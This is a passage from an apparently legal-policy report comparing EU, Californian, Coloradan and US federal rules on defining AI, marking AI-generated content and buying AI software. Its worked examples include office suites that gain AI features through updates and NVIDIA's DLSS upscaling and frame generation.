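| Translation tool | No | Depends on the model | Yes | No |
| Code assistant | Not for code, but yes for longer explanations in prose | Usually | Yes | No |

The laws agree most closely on the image generator. The only uncertainty is whether its model can do enough different things to count as general-purpose. That affects the model provider's duties, but the generator's output must be marked either way.

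California's definition of generative AI covers the chatbot, but the state does not require marks on the text it writes. Marking text is technically difficult, but the EU still requires providers to do it, taking feasibility and cost into account. A fabricated news article could therefore need a hidden mark in the EU that California does not require.

A translation tool trained on pairs of sentences fits California's definition because it writes new sentences like them. The European Commission exempts AI translations of text from marking because it considers them minor alterations, but it requires marks on AI summaries. There is some logic to this distinction, since a translation is supposed to keep the whole meaning of the original, while a summary leaves things out. But a bad translation can reverse a politician's meaning, which a fair summary would not do.

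If the tool instead dubbed the politician's speech into Spanish in a copy of her own voice, the EU and California would probably both require a mark. The European Commission lists realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need one, and California's duties cover audio.

The two risks behind output-based definitions, deception and copying, apply differently to the code assistant. A sorting function deceives few people about the world, so the EU has little reason to require that it be marked. Copying is a more serious concern because the assistant may have learned from code that programmers published under licences with conditions, so AB 2013 serves a purpose here that a marking law does not.

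### "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" content

Most of these examples classify content as either produced by a machine or not, but people and AI often work on the same text or picture. Independent experts tried to address this when drafting the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling. Their first draft, in December 2025, distinguished "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content and set different disclosure requirements for each. The second draft, in March 2026, removed the distinction.

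The official explanation was that the new draft was simpler and more flexible. AI Central's *What Counts as AI-Generated?*, a commentary from that month, suggests that the drafters tried and failed to define the scheme's most important boundary. It compares a photographer who uses AI to remove a power line from a landscape with a propagandist who generates a fake picture of a politician. Both use generative AI, and the commentary objects that deployers had no criteria for deciding at what point between these cases a label becomes necessary.

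The final code appeared on 10 June 2026. It is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and gives providers and deployers practical steps for meeting their duties. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a marking scheme with several layers. One layer is digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to a file with a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if someone tampers with it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

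Several layers are needed because each can fail. A screenshot discards the metadata, and AI Central reports that most social media platforms were still removing it from uploaded files. It also cites an audit of 50 generative systems that found invisible watermarks in only eight. That audit was done before the EU's duties began, so it is better evidence of how unprepared providers were than of how many comply now.

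The Commission's July guidelines supply some of the criteria that were missing in March. The test is whether AI changed the content enough to affect its meaning, style or intent, and the guidelines do not restore the two categories. Removing a power line from a landscape photograph for a calendar would probably not meet this test. If an estate agent removed a power line from a picture of a house for sale, the edit would hide something that buyers care about, and the picture would probably need a mark. The duty to mark falls on the software's provider, but the software may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

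California keeps its own distinction by requiring the hidden data to show whether the system "created or altered" the content. The statute does not define where alteration ends and creation begins. If a user uploads a rough sketch of a castle and the system returns a detailed painting with the same outline, a provider could reasonably choose either word.

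## Procurement rules and the exemption for common commercial products

Governments also set rules for the AI they buy. These rules apply through contracts, so they bind only agencies and their suppliers. The US federal rules exempt many ordinary products that contain AI, including most word processors.

The argument for the exemption is that reviewing every product with AI features would take too much time. Email programs, browsers and spreadsheets now contain features built with machine learning, and a large agency buys thousands of software products. If an agency had 2,000 such products and a proper review of each took 20 hours, the reviews would take 40,000 hours, about a year's work for 20 full-time staff. Many of those products would pose no more risk than a spelling checker. Vendors also update their products several times a year, so the reviews would have to be repeated continually.

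The current administration wants fewer reviews in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) promises that accountability for AI will mirror the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". In an accompanying statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had been slow to adopt AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

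### Three federal definitions

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces almost every definition of AI in existing or proposed law to one of four families. One of them begins with section 238(g) of the defence authorisation act for 2019. OMB's *M-21-06*, an earlier White House memorandum, reproduces the definition, which has five alternative parts. Software has to fit only one of them:

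- a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that improves by learning from data
- a system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities
- a system designed to think or act like a human
- a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
- a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

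The second and third parts are hard to apply because they compare software with people. The second part could include route-planning software even if a programmer wrote every rule it follows, because a person planning a delivery route would use human-like planning.

Congress adopted another definition in 2020, at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). It resembles the OECD's 2019 definition but adds that AI systems perceive their surroundings, build models from what they perceive and use "model inference" to formulate options. President Trump's 2025 executive order on AI leadership uses this definition, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

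The third definition, of an "AI system", comes from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. It includes any software that operates "in whole or in part" using machine learning or other forms of AI, whether the developer built it mainly for AI or added AI to an existing system. The algorithms can be "dynamic or static", so a model that stopped learning before release still counts. But the definition excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The Act's examples are a word processor and a map navigation system.

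The exemption may spread to other laws. A House bill that Rep. Lieu's office (2026) drafted in April repeats the whole definition, including its mention of a word processor.

### Simple models count, but rules alone do not

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

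OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), takes its definition of AI from section 238(g) but excludes systems whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules. One example is robotic process automation, in which software copies figures from one form to another by imitating a clerk's clicks. The definition also excludes systems that learn only by repeating an observed practice exactly, such as a program that records a clerk's clicks and replays them. The hand-written route planner is therefore not AI under M-25-21, although the statute's second part might suggest that it is.

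OMB specifies that "no system should be considered too simple" to qualify as AI because of the type of model, its number of parameters or the amount of training data. For US agencies, this settles whether simple statistical models count as AI, which European banks have been arguing about. The three-input logistic regression from the earlier example would count if a federal lending programme used it, and the agency could not exclude it by applying the European Commission's tests of age and performance.

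M-25-21's definition of AI, like the EU's, leaves out Robodebt's averaging formula. It also leaves out the medical expert system that the EU treats as AI, if doctors wrote all its rules.

### Which products are exempt

M-25-22 uses the "AI system" definition with its exemption. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agencies should consider two factors when they decide whether a product is exempt:

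1. Is the product widely available to the public for commercial use, or did someone specialise or customise it for an agency?
2. Does the product have substantial purposes other than AI, or is AI a primary purpose?

OMB gives word processing software as an example. A common word processor that uses AI to suggest text or correct spelling would probably be exempt, but one that people use primarily for its AI functions probably would not. In *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025), the law firm Covington reads the memorandum as aimed at software that buyers use mainly for its AI, rather than software that "happens to incorporate AI".

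A product appears to qualify for the exemption only if it is widely available and AI is not its main purpose. A public chatbot would not qualify, because AI is its main purpose. Neither would a case-management system that a contractor builds for one agency, even if machine-learned search is only one of its many functions, because the system is not widely available.

The second factor depends partly on how a product is used, so the result can change even if the vendor changes nothing. For example, if half of an agency's staff open the word processor only to have its AI draft letters, it begins to resemble OMB's example of a covered product. The memorandum sets no percentage and gives no method for measuring use.

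Neither factor measures risk. A feature that summarises medical evidence for disability claims could do more harm in a product that every agency owns than in a specialist one that a single office uses. Millions of customers may find faults that an agency would miss, but most of them use the product to summarise meetings and would not notice if it left out the symptoms that decide a claim.

The exemption could also become more important. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* reports that OMB used a later memorandum, M-26-12, to push agencies to buy more commercial products, after finding that over two-thirds of contract spending in the 2024 financial year was non-commercial. Not all commercial products are "common", but they are more likely to meet the first factor than custom-built ones.

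M-25-22 also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally. For example, it does not cover a chatbot that a consultant chooses to use to draft a report an agency has ordered. OMB asks agencies, however, to consider whether some contracts should require vendors to disclose such use.

### High-impact AI

The exemption affects an agency's obligations when it buys a product much more than when it uses one. M-25-21 applies to "AI" rather than "AI systems", and its requirements apply to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole product. OMB repeats the definition of an AI system in M-25-21, including the exemption, but does not use it to set the memorandum's scope. An AI function in an exempt word processor can therefore still be subject to M-25-21.

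The heaviest duties are for high-impact AI, which M-25-21 defines as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to jobs and credit. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. M-25-22 restates the definition but uses the phrase "the primary basis", which is narrower. If a recruiter gives equal weight to an AI ranking and an interview, the ranking could be a principal basis for the decision without being the primary one. M-25-21's wording should prevail, since M-25-22 is meant only to repeat it.

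OMB lists uses of AI that it presumes are high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for a decision. They include screening candidates for federal jobs and deciding who can receive federal loans or keep a benefit. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

For high-impact uses, an agency must test the AI and assess its likely effects before deployment, and someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment. The agency must also train its operators, monitor the results, and give people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any AI function that does not comply. Small pilot programmes are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, and the officer can also waive individual requirements.

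FAS, a science policy organisation, found that agencies and vendors had difficulty combining AI guidance with the ordinary procurement rules, particularly in deciding when to assess risk. An exemption at the time of purchase adds to that difficulty because it removes the most obvious occasion to ask how staff will use the product.

### GSA's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, spent much of 2026 writing a standard clause on AI. During that time, it changed how the clause treats ordinary office software.

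The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), borrowed the definition in the Advancing American AI Act, so it left out common commercial products. It covered other AI broadly. Within thirty days of winning a contract, contractors would have had to disclose all AI systems they used to perform it. They also could not have used any AI components that foreign entities developed or controlled.

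On 17 June, GSA published a second draft for comment, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It covered only large language models. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applied when a model would process government data, unless the AI was embedded in a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these exceptions were too vague because the draft did not define "common commercial product". The draft's examples were consumer tools, so it was unclear whether a large business platform with an AI assistant would qualify. It was also unclear when a new product becomes common. The group suggested using "commercial product" instead,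 which federal purchasing rules already define. That would be clearer, but it would exempt much more, including specialist software that few people use.

The coalition also objected to the word "embedded". Many products contain no language model and send text to another company's model through an application programming interface (API). The coalition argued that these products present the same risk as those with an embedded model. But the clause was about safeguarding data, and a product that sends an agency's documents to a second company gives one more organisation the chance to lose or misuse them, even though the two kinds of product look identical to the user.

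PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, also asked GSA to clarify the scope. The coalition objected to the clause's requirements, pointing out that most contractors use or adapt someone else's model and cannot inspect its training data or guarantee its neutrality. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, which included the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

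GSA adopted the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the text contains changes some industry groups had requested. For example, the clause caps a contractor's liability for the cost of removing a model at 25% of the affected order, and it generally excludes AI that contractors use only internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

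GSA's AI contract clause, however, can cover word processors, which Congress chose as an example of an exempt product. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, agents and an "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool" among the products covered. The clause applies only if the language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data.

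OMB's exemption saves agencies from reviewing harmless features, but the clause has reason to cover familiar products, because an employee can paste a confidential document into one as easily as into a new product. If an agency doesn't want the feature, and so doesn't require the language model, use it or let it process government data, the clause is automatically removed from the contract.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final text a significant improvement on the earlier drafts (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, thinks several parts could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

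### An office suite that gains AI by update

Suppose an agency buys a popular office suite in January 2025, on a one-year contract renewable each January. At first the suite has no features that learned from data, so it is not an AI system and the agency does not need the exemption.

In November 2025 the vendor adds a summariser that runs on a large language model. M-25-22 applies to purchases that agencies advertise on or after 30 September 2025, and to renewals after that date. A software update is neither, so the agency doesn't need to do a review in November. When the contract comes up for renewal in January 2026, the agency should ask whether it is now buying an AI system. The suite is widely available, and people still use it mainly to write documents and fill in spreadsheets, so the exemption probably holds.

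The agency might not know that it has a question to answer. OMB recommends that agencies consider requiring vendors to give notice before they add AI features, but it lists this term among those for contracts that already involve AI systems. The office suite contract did not involve an AI system when the agency signed it, so it may not include a notice term. Unless the vendor volunteers the information, the agency has to rely on an employee noticing the new feature.

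From October 2026, GSA's clause may also apply. If the agency bought the suite through GSA, a contracting officer may add the clause to the existing contract but does not have to. In a new contract, the officer must decide whether the summariser is a "material feature" of a product with hundreds of functions. It is much easier to decide whether the summariser handles government data, because any employee who uses it on an internal memo has given it some.

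In November 2026, the vendor adds a tool, trained on past hiring decisions, that scores job applicants. The personnel office turns it on and uses its scores to choose which 50 of 1,000 applicants to interview.

The suite as a whole is still a common product with substantial non-AI purposes, so the agency could argue that M-25-22 exempts it at the next renewal. The argument fails if the vendor sells the ranking tool as a separate add-on, since AI would then be the main purpose of what the agency is buying. It is weaker if the vendor adapts the tool to the agency's hiring records. OMB's factors refer to the "product" but do not specify whether a tool included in a larger suite counts as a separate product.

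GSA's clause covers large language models, so it may not apply to the ranking tool. A tool based on boosted decision trees would fall outside it, even though a bad ranking could lose someone a job.

M-25-21 does apply, because the ranking is a principal basis for rejecting 950 people and screening applicants is on OMB's list. The personnel office should have tested the tool and completed an impact assessment before turning it on.

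| Stage | Does M-25-22 exempt the suite? | Does GSA's clause apply? | Is the use high-impact under M-25-21? | Who has to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025: no AI | No exemption needed | Not yet in force | No | Nobody |
| November 2025: summariser | Probably | From October 2026, if the officer adds it or the agency signs a new contract, and the feature is material | Only if summaries become a principal basis for serious decisions | The contracting officer at renewal, and staff who rely on the summaries |
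| November 2026: applicant ranking | Arguable; not if the vendor sells the tool separately | Only if the tool uses a large language model | Yes | The personnel office and the chief AI officer |

The chief AI officer must have a process for identifying high-impact uses, but it works only if the personnel office reports that it has started using the tool. M-25-21 also calls for a new assessment after a "significant modification" to an AI system, which does not help here because nobody assessed the suite in the first place. GSA's clause requires contractors to report changes within seven days only if they are material and make a language model more biased, less safe or less accurate, so a new feature might not have to be reported.

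Even after the agency notices, the exemption can make the tool harder to test. OMB wants contracts for AI systems to guarantee agencies the access and time they need for testing, but a contract for an exempt office suite may contain no such guarantee. OMB allows an agency without access to the model to test it by submitting inputs and studying the results. The personnel office could, for example, run old applications through the tool and compare its scores with experienced recruiters' decisions. But if the vendor won't explain what data the tool was trained on, the agency may have to turn it off.

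Agencies could avoid most of this if every software contract, including those for exempt products, required vendors to give notice before adding an AI feature and let an administrator keep the feature off until someone approves it. Vendors already announce most new features to their customers, so the notice would add little work for them. The agency would still have to read the notice, but it would need to review only the new feature, not the other products on its list.

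### The EU's model clauses

European public bodies can use contracts to regulate software that the AI Act leaves out. In 2018, before the EU proposed the Act, Amsterdam wrote standard terms for buying "algorithmic systems". The European Commission (2023) published draft model clauses based on those terms and on the Act's planned requirements for high-risk systems.

The clauses are mainly for AI, with one version for high-risk systems and another for the rest. According to the European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses*, a public body may also use either version for algorithmic systems that do not qualify as AI, including simpler rule-based software, if their effect on individuals or society justifies it. A city that buys a benefits calculator with Robodebt's averaging formula could therefore hold the supplier to requirements that the Act would not impose.

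The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement are optional, and an updated edition appeared on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* describes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other AI, and a commentary. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the update "really minor" and says the commentary offers little help with putting the clauses into practice.

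Sanchez-Graells's earlier criticism matters more for rule-based software. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he warned that the 2023 light version had no default terms on quality management, corrective action or audits, so a buyer who started from it might ask for too little. A city buying a rule-based benefits calculator would probably start from the light version unless it knew to choose the stricter one, because software that is not AI cannot be high-risk AI.

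Unlike legislation, the contract clauses give rights only to the city, so they don't cover a claimant wrongly said to owe a debt, who is not a party to the contract. The clauses also don't apply if the city's own staff write the formula, because there is no supplier and therefore no contract.

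## Whether upscaling, frame generation and other embedded machine learning are covered

Many ordinary products, such as cameras, games and word processors, contain embedded machine learning, meaning a learned model that works as one feature of the product. US procurement rules exempt common commercial products of this kind. The EU's AI Act has no such exemption, so the same legal tests apply to a feature that sharpens the picture in a video game as to a chatbot.

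Games are a useful test case because they combine several related techniques. Some only enlarge a picture, while others redraw what is in it.

### Upscaling

A game engine renders a frame by calculating the colour of each pixel from a three-dimensional model of the scene, so rendering more pixels takes more time. A 4K screen has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, exactly four times as many as a 1080p picture, which has 1,920 × 1,080. If the engine renders a frame at 1080p for a 4K screen, it produces only a quarter of the pixels the screen displays, and upscaling fills in the rest.

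The simplest upscaling method uses a fixed formula. If two neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 40 and 200, a new pixel halfway between them gets the average, 120. This is quick, but it blurs sharp edges and can't recover anything that fell between the rendered pixels, such as a thin wire.

Learned upscaling uses information from earlier frames as well. The engine shifts its viewpoint by a fraction of a pixel each frame, so successive frames sample slightly different points in the scene. It also supplies motion vectors, which record how far each point has moved across the screen. If a lamp post has moved six pixels to the left since the last frame, the upscaler finds its earlier colour six pixels to the right. A neural network then combines the old and new samples. When the lamp post uncovers a patch of wall that no recent frame showed, the network has no old samples and estimates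 the missing pixels from their surroundings.

The best-known product of this type is DLSS (Deep Learning Super Sampling), which the chip maker NVIDIA released in 2018. More than 750 games include it, according to NVIDIA (2026).

### Frame generation

Frame generation creates whole frames that the engine never rendered. Usually the software takes two rendered frames and estimates what the screen would have shown in between. If a ball is at pixel 100 in the first frame and pixel 160 in the second, five generated frames would place it at 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150. Some software instead predicts the frames that come after the latest rendered one.

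The savings from the two techniques multiply. If the engine renders only one frame in six, at 1080p for a 4K screen, it calculates 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24 of the displayed pixels. This matches NVIDIA's statement that DLSS 4.5, launched in January 2026, uses AI to draw 23 of every 24 pixels.

### DLSS 5

Earlier versions of DLSS mainly made games run faster, while DLSS 5 changes how they look. Its model takes the colours and motion vectors of each frame and adds more realistic lighting and materials, such as the glow of light passing through skin or the sheen on fabric. NVIDIA says the model recognises hair, skin and lighting conditions from a single frame. Studios can adjust the strength of the effect and the colours, and mask parts of the picture. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, described the result as "blending handcrafted rendering with generative AI".

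DLSS 5 is now on sale. Tom's Hardware's *DLSS 5 officially launches inside NBA 2K27* reported on 4 September 2026 that the software was available in one basketball game and ran only on NVIDIA's newest series of graphics cards. The following month, NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026) announced support for a second game and a model twice as fast.

Reactions to the March preview were mixed, according to *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here's What To Expect* (Killian, 2026). Killian found the release version in line with that preview, apart from six months of optimisation. Noqta, a technology site, reported that testers had praised the lighting, but some gamers and developers thought characters' faces sometimes looked different from the original art. Under EU law, that complaint matters more than the number of pixels the AI draws.

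### Whether an upscaler is an AI system

An upscaler that uses a fixed formula is not an AI system under the EU definition, because people wrote the formula. The same is true of an upscaler that combines earlier frames using only hand-written rules, even if its picture is as good as a neural network's.

A learned upscaler appears to meet the definition, because its parameters came from training data and it infers from each frame how to generate new pixels. One of the European Commission's examples of an AI system learns to recognise objects by predicting missing pixels. An upscaler has a different purpose, but it also learns to predict pixels that are missing from its input.

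The best counter-argument is the optimisation exclusion for learned models that only speed up or approximate an established calculation, as in the Commission's weather forecasting example. Rendering is also a physics-based calculation, though of light rather than air, and an upscaler approximates the pixels the engine would have calculated with more time. The argument fits Ray Reconstruction particularly well, because this DLSS 4.5 feature estimates lighting from the limited number of light rays the engine has traced. NVIDIA's *Gamescom 2026* (2026) announced the feature's release for 30 games.

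But a learned upscaler is probably an AI system. Its estimates go straight to the screen, whereas the learned model in the weather example feeds its estimates back into the equations that produce the forecast. The upscaler's network therefore produces most of the output instead of just speeding up one step. If its pictures need no mark, this makes little practical difference, because the only remaining duty is likely to be the one on staff literacy.

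The exclusion is much less convincing for DLSS 5. The model receives only colours and motion vectors, with no list of the lamps in the room or measurements of the skin, so it has to rely on patterns from its training. This weakens an argument NVIDIA could make, that the model approximates the slower calculation used for film, where NVIDIA says a frame can take hours, compared with about 16 milliseconds in a game. fxguide's *NVIDIA’s new real-time neural rendering with DLSS 5* describes a change in how software constructs images, not only in how fast it does so.

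DLSS 5 also makes rendering slower, so it is hard to describe the model as a way of speeding up a calculation. NVIDIA advertised 370 frames a second for NBA 2K27 at 4K on its RTX 5090 card, against 240 with DLSS off. Tom's Hardware points out that five of every six of those frames were generated, so the engine was rendering only about 61 a second, and at 1080p. That is about a quarter as many as it rendered with DLSS off.

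### Marks on upscaled and generated frames

Two parts of the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines might release an upscaled frame from the marking duty in Article 50(2).

Paragraph 64 excludes content that comes from simple data processing and is not specifically AI-generated, "for example a rendered frame". The Commission does not explain the example. It most naturally means that a frame the engine calculated in the usual way does not need a mark just because the game uses AI elsewhere, perhaps to control an opponent. The phrase is hard to apply to a frame in which a neural network supplied three-quarters of the pixels, and harder to apply to one that the engine never rendered.

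The exceptions in paragraphs 90 to 92 are more helpful. One is for standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. The other is for systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's examples of what these exceptions allow include:

- rescaling a video clip
- reducing noise without changing the meaning
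- sharpening for clarity
- filling in pixels for clarity or to fit a different screen shape
- limited video stabilisation.

Upscaling a game frame is almost the same operation as rescaling a video clip, and the picture shows the same scene before and after. So ordinary upscaling probably needs no mark, although none of these examples mentions games.

It is less certain whether frame generation is covered. The exception for standard editing does not apply to new content, and NVIDIA describes the technique as "generating entirely new frames". But the exception for minor alterations has no such condition, and the examples include automatic transition clips and small changes to playback speed. To slow a clip slightly and keep the motion smooth, editing software may have to create frames in between, much as frame generation does in a game.

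The better test is whether the new frames change what a viewer understands. If a ball in a video game hits the floor between two rendered frames and bounces back to the same height, the software might draw it hovering in the air. That is false, but at 61 rendered frames a second the gap lasts about 16 milliseconds, too short to mislead anyone. The same technique could mislead viewers of security footage with one frame every ten seconds. A man who entered a shop and came out between two frames might appear to have walked past. The European Commission requires a mark on realistic video of events that did not occur, so the security footage would probably need one even though the game does not.

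The share of pixels drawn by AI doesn't determine whether a work needs a mark. A photograph may need one because AI changed a single face, even though a game that uses AI for 23 of every 24 pixels may not.

### Altered faces

DLSS 5 is the hardest case because it can relight faces. The European Commission lists "face replacement or substantial facial modification" and altering a person's skin colour among the changes that require a mark, while minor adjustments to colour and brightness do not. Relighting a face could fall into either category, depending on how much the model changes its appearance.

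NVIDIA says that DLSS 5 keeps the structure and meaning of the original scene, which is close to the wording of the exception for minor alterations. That description is reasonable if the model only adds a softer shadow under a character's chin, but giving her fuller lips and younger skin changes the character. The Commission also counts changes in style, and DLSS 5 is meant to make games look more like photographs. A studio that chose the settings could argue that it intended the final picture, but this argument is weaker if, as the critics reported, a face differs from the original art direction.

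The first game to use DLSS 5 carries a greater risk of deception because its characters are real people. NBA 2K27 builds its basketball players from 3D scans, according to Tom's Hardware. A short clip of a real athlete shoving a referee might deceive people about real events, while a more realistic picture of a fictional wizard is unlikely to. As with the fake video of the mayor, someone who posts the clip for fun need not label it, so the provider's mark would be the only sign of its origin required by the Act.

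Even if DLSS 5 alters faces substantially, paragraph 88 may exempt its provider from marking the output. The European Commission says that providers may be exempt for real-time content, such as video games, if people consume it immediately and nobody records, stores or spreads it. The exemption also requires that marking is technically infeasible and that the people who see the content know that AI generated or altered it.

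A notice at the start of a session would satisfy the condition on awareness. The condition on feasibility is harder for the provider to meet. Under paragraph 81, feasibility depends on the available technology, not on one company's resources. Pixels on a screen are not in a file that could carry metadata, so the mark would have to be a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself. A graphics chip that can redraw every face in a frame can probably also add a watermark, although making it survive video compression is harder. Marking is even easier on GeForce NOW, NVIDIA's cloud service, which also offers DLSS 5 (NVIDIA, 2026), because the company's servers already turn the game into a video stream.

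The condition on recording causes the most trouble, because many players save clips or broadcast their games live. The exemption seems to end just when a mark becomes useful. A sensible solution would be to leave the picture unmarked during play and add the mark whenever the recording software saves or streams it. Paragraph 74 of the guidelines allows this by letting providers add marks after generation, provided the recording software can detect that DLSS 5 was on.

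DLSS 5 launched too late to get the extra time given to older systems, so if the duty covers it, the duty has applied since launch.

### The chip maker or the game studio

The marking duty falls on the provider, which for DLSS is NVIDIA, because it develops DLSS and supplies it under its own name. The European Commission's description of a provider includes foreign companies and free products, so NVIDIA qualifies even though it is American and charges buyers of its cards nothing extra for DLSS.

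On the other hand, DLSS needs colours and motion vectors from a game to produce a picture, and the studio has to connect DLSS to the game. The Commission's example of a provider is a company whose application customers can use "without the need for modifications or additional components". The complete AI system is therefore arguably the game, which the studio sells under its own name.

Under paragraph 11, a company also becomes a provider if it modifies an existing generative system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A studio that retrains an upscaler on its own artwork would probably qualify, but one that only adjusts NVIDIA's sliders for strength and colour probably would not. NVIDIA is therefore the more likely provider of DLSS, but a regulator could also hold the studio responsible for the game.

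NVIDIA can add a watermark once for all games, but it does not know what each character is supposed to look like. The studio knows this and can mask the faces, but it does not control the model. The European Commission lets a provider rely on an upstream company's mark, although the provider must still show that it complies. If both companies are providers, the cheapest arrangement is for NVIDIA to build the mark and for studios to leave it on.

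### California and Colorado

Read literally, the phrase "derived synthetic content" in California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) could include the output of a learned upscaler, because engineers train the upscaler to imitate high-quality images. But few people would call an enlarged picture of the same scene synthetic content, and a court might limit the phrase to the output of software that adds new content. DLSS 5 is more likely to meet the definition because it adds lighting and materials that were not in the frame it received. Unlike EU law, the 2024 text of SB 942 makes no exception for standard editing or minor alterations, so more depends on how a court reads the definition.

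The law did not apply to a small studio with its own upscaler until SB 1000 removed the user threshold. Such a studio now has to work out whether its upscaler counts as generative AI.

A video game that uses an upscaler may still qualify for the exemption for games without user-generated content. A detective game in which the studio made every scene and character should qualify. A game in which players build and share their own levels probably would not, even if it used the same upscaler.

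The exemption fits NVIDIA less well. California places the duty on whoever produces the generative AI system, which for DLSS would be NVIDIA, and DLSS is not itself a game. If a court read the exemption strictly, the studio could sell its game unmarked, but NVIDIA would have to mark the game's pictures. Treating DLSS as part of whichever game it runs in would make more sense. The exemption would then protect NVIDIA in the detective story but not in the game with shared levels.

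AB 2013, California's law on training data, has no exemption for games. If DLSS 5 is generative AI, NVIDIA would therefore have to publish a summary of the data used to train it, whether or not its pictures need a mark.

Under Colorado's much simpler test, a feature that adds pixels to a game is not automated decision-making technology (ADMT), whatever method it uses, because it does not help anyone make a decision about a person.

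### Cameras, microphones, keyboards and spam filters

The same questions arise with phone cameras, which in poor light may combine several exposures and use a neural network to add detail. The European Commission's guidelines exclude plain recordings of the physical world from marking and treat sharpening for clarity as a minor alteration. But the network might turn a blurred "8" on a distant car's number plate into a crisp "B", making the picture clearer but wrong. On a natural reading of the guidelines, this goes beyond sharpening because it changes the information in the picture, yet the phone cannot detect the error.

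Noise suppression on a call has a similar limit. Removing traffic noise needs no mark, but a program that filled in a lost syllable and turned "I can't come" into "I can come" would alter the meaning. Autocorrect is plainly exempt when it fixes "recieve", but the Commission says a mark is required when a keyboard rewrites a whole message in a different style.

In the table, "stated" means that a regulator or statute gives the answer for that kind of feature, and "reading" means that the author reached the answer by applying the general rules. Except in the first row, the table assumes that each feature learned from data.

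| Feature | EU: is it an AI system? | EU: must the provider mark the output? | California: must the provider mark the output? | Colorado: is it ADMT? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-formula upscaling | No (reading) | No (reading) | No (reading) | No (reading) |
| Learned upscaling in a game | Probably (reading) | Probably not (reading) | Probably not (reading) | No (reading) |
| Frame generation in a game | Probably (reading) | Uncertain, but probably not (reading) | Uncertain; the game exemption may apply (reading) | No (reading) |
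| DLSS 5 on faces | Yes (reading) | Yes if it changes them substantially, unless the real-time exemption applies (reading) | Probably, unless the game exemption applies (reading) | No (reading) |
| Phone camera that adds detail | Yes (reading) | Not for sharpening (stated); yes if it changes the content (reading) | Uncertain (reading) | No (reading) |
| Noise suppression | Yes (reading) | No, if the meaning stays the same (stated) | Uncertain, but probably not (reading) | No (reading) |
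| Autocorrect | Yes (reading) | No (stated) | No, because the duty does not cover text (stated) | No, for spell-checking (stated) |
| Spam filter | Yes (stated) | No, for signals that only machines read (stated) | No, because it only sorts messages (reading) | No (stated) |

Most of these features probably count as AI in the EU, but few of them need their output marked. The exceptions exclude most of what a narrower definition would otherwise have to exclude. They also have an advantage over a list of exempt products, because they can treat two uses of one feature differently. For example, camera software is exempt when it sharpens a leaf but may not be when it invents a number plate. The disadvantage is that the provider has to design the mark before it knows which picture the customer will take.

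Colorado's column would stay the same even if a company used one of these features in making a decision. If an insurer's software valued a damaged car from an enhanced photograph, the valuation software would be ADMT because its output helps decide the claim, while the camera would only have supplied the picture. An error in the enhancement could still cost the customer money, and a reviewer who looked only at the enhanced photograph would miss the error.

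### Steam's disclosure rule

Game developers also face a private rule from Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. Since January 2024, Valve has required them to disclose their use of generative AI, and it shows much of each disclosure to customers. Valve can decline to release a game that breaks the rule, but the rule carries no legal penalty.

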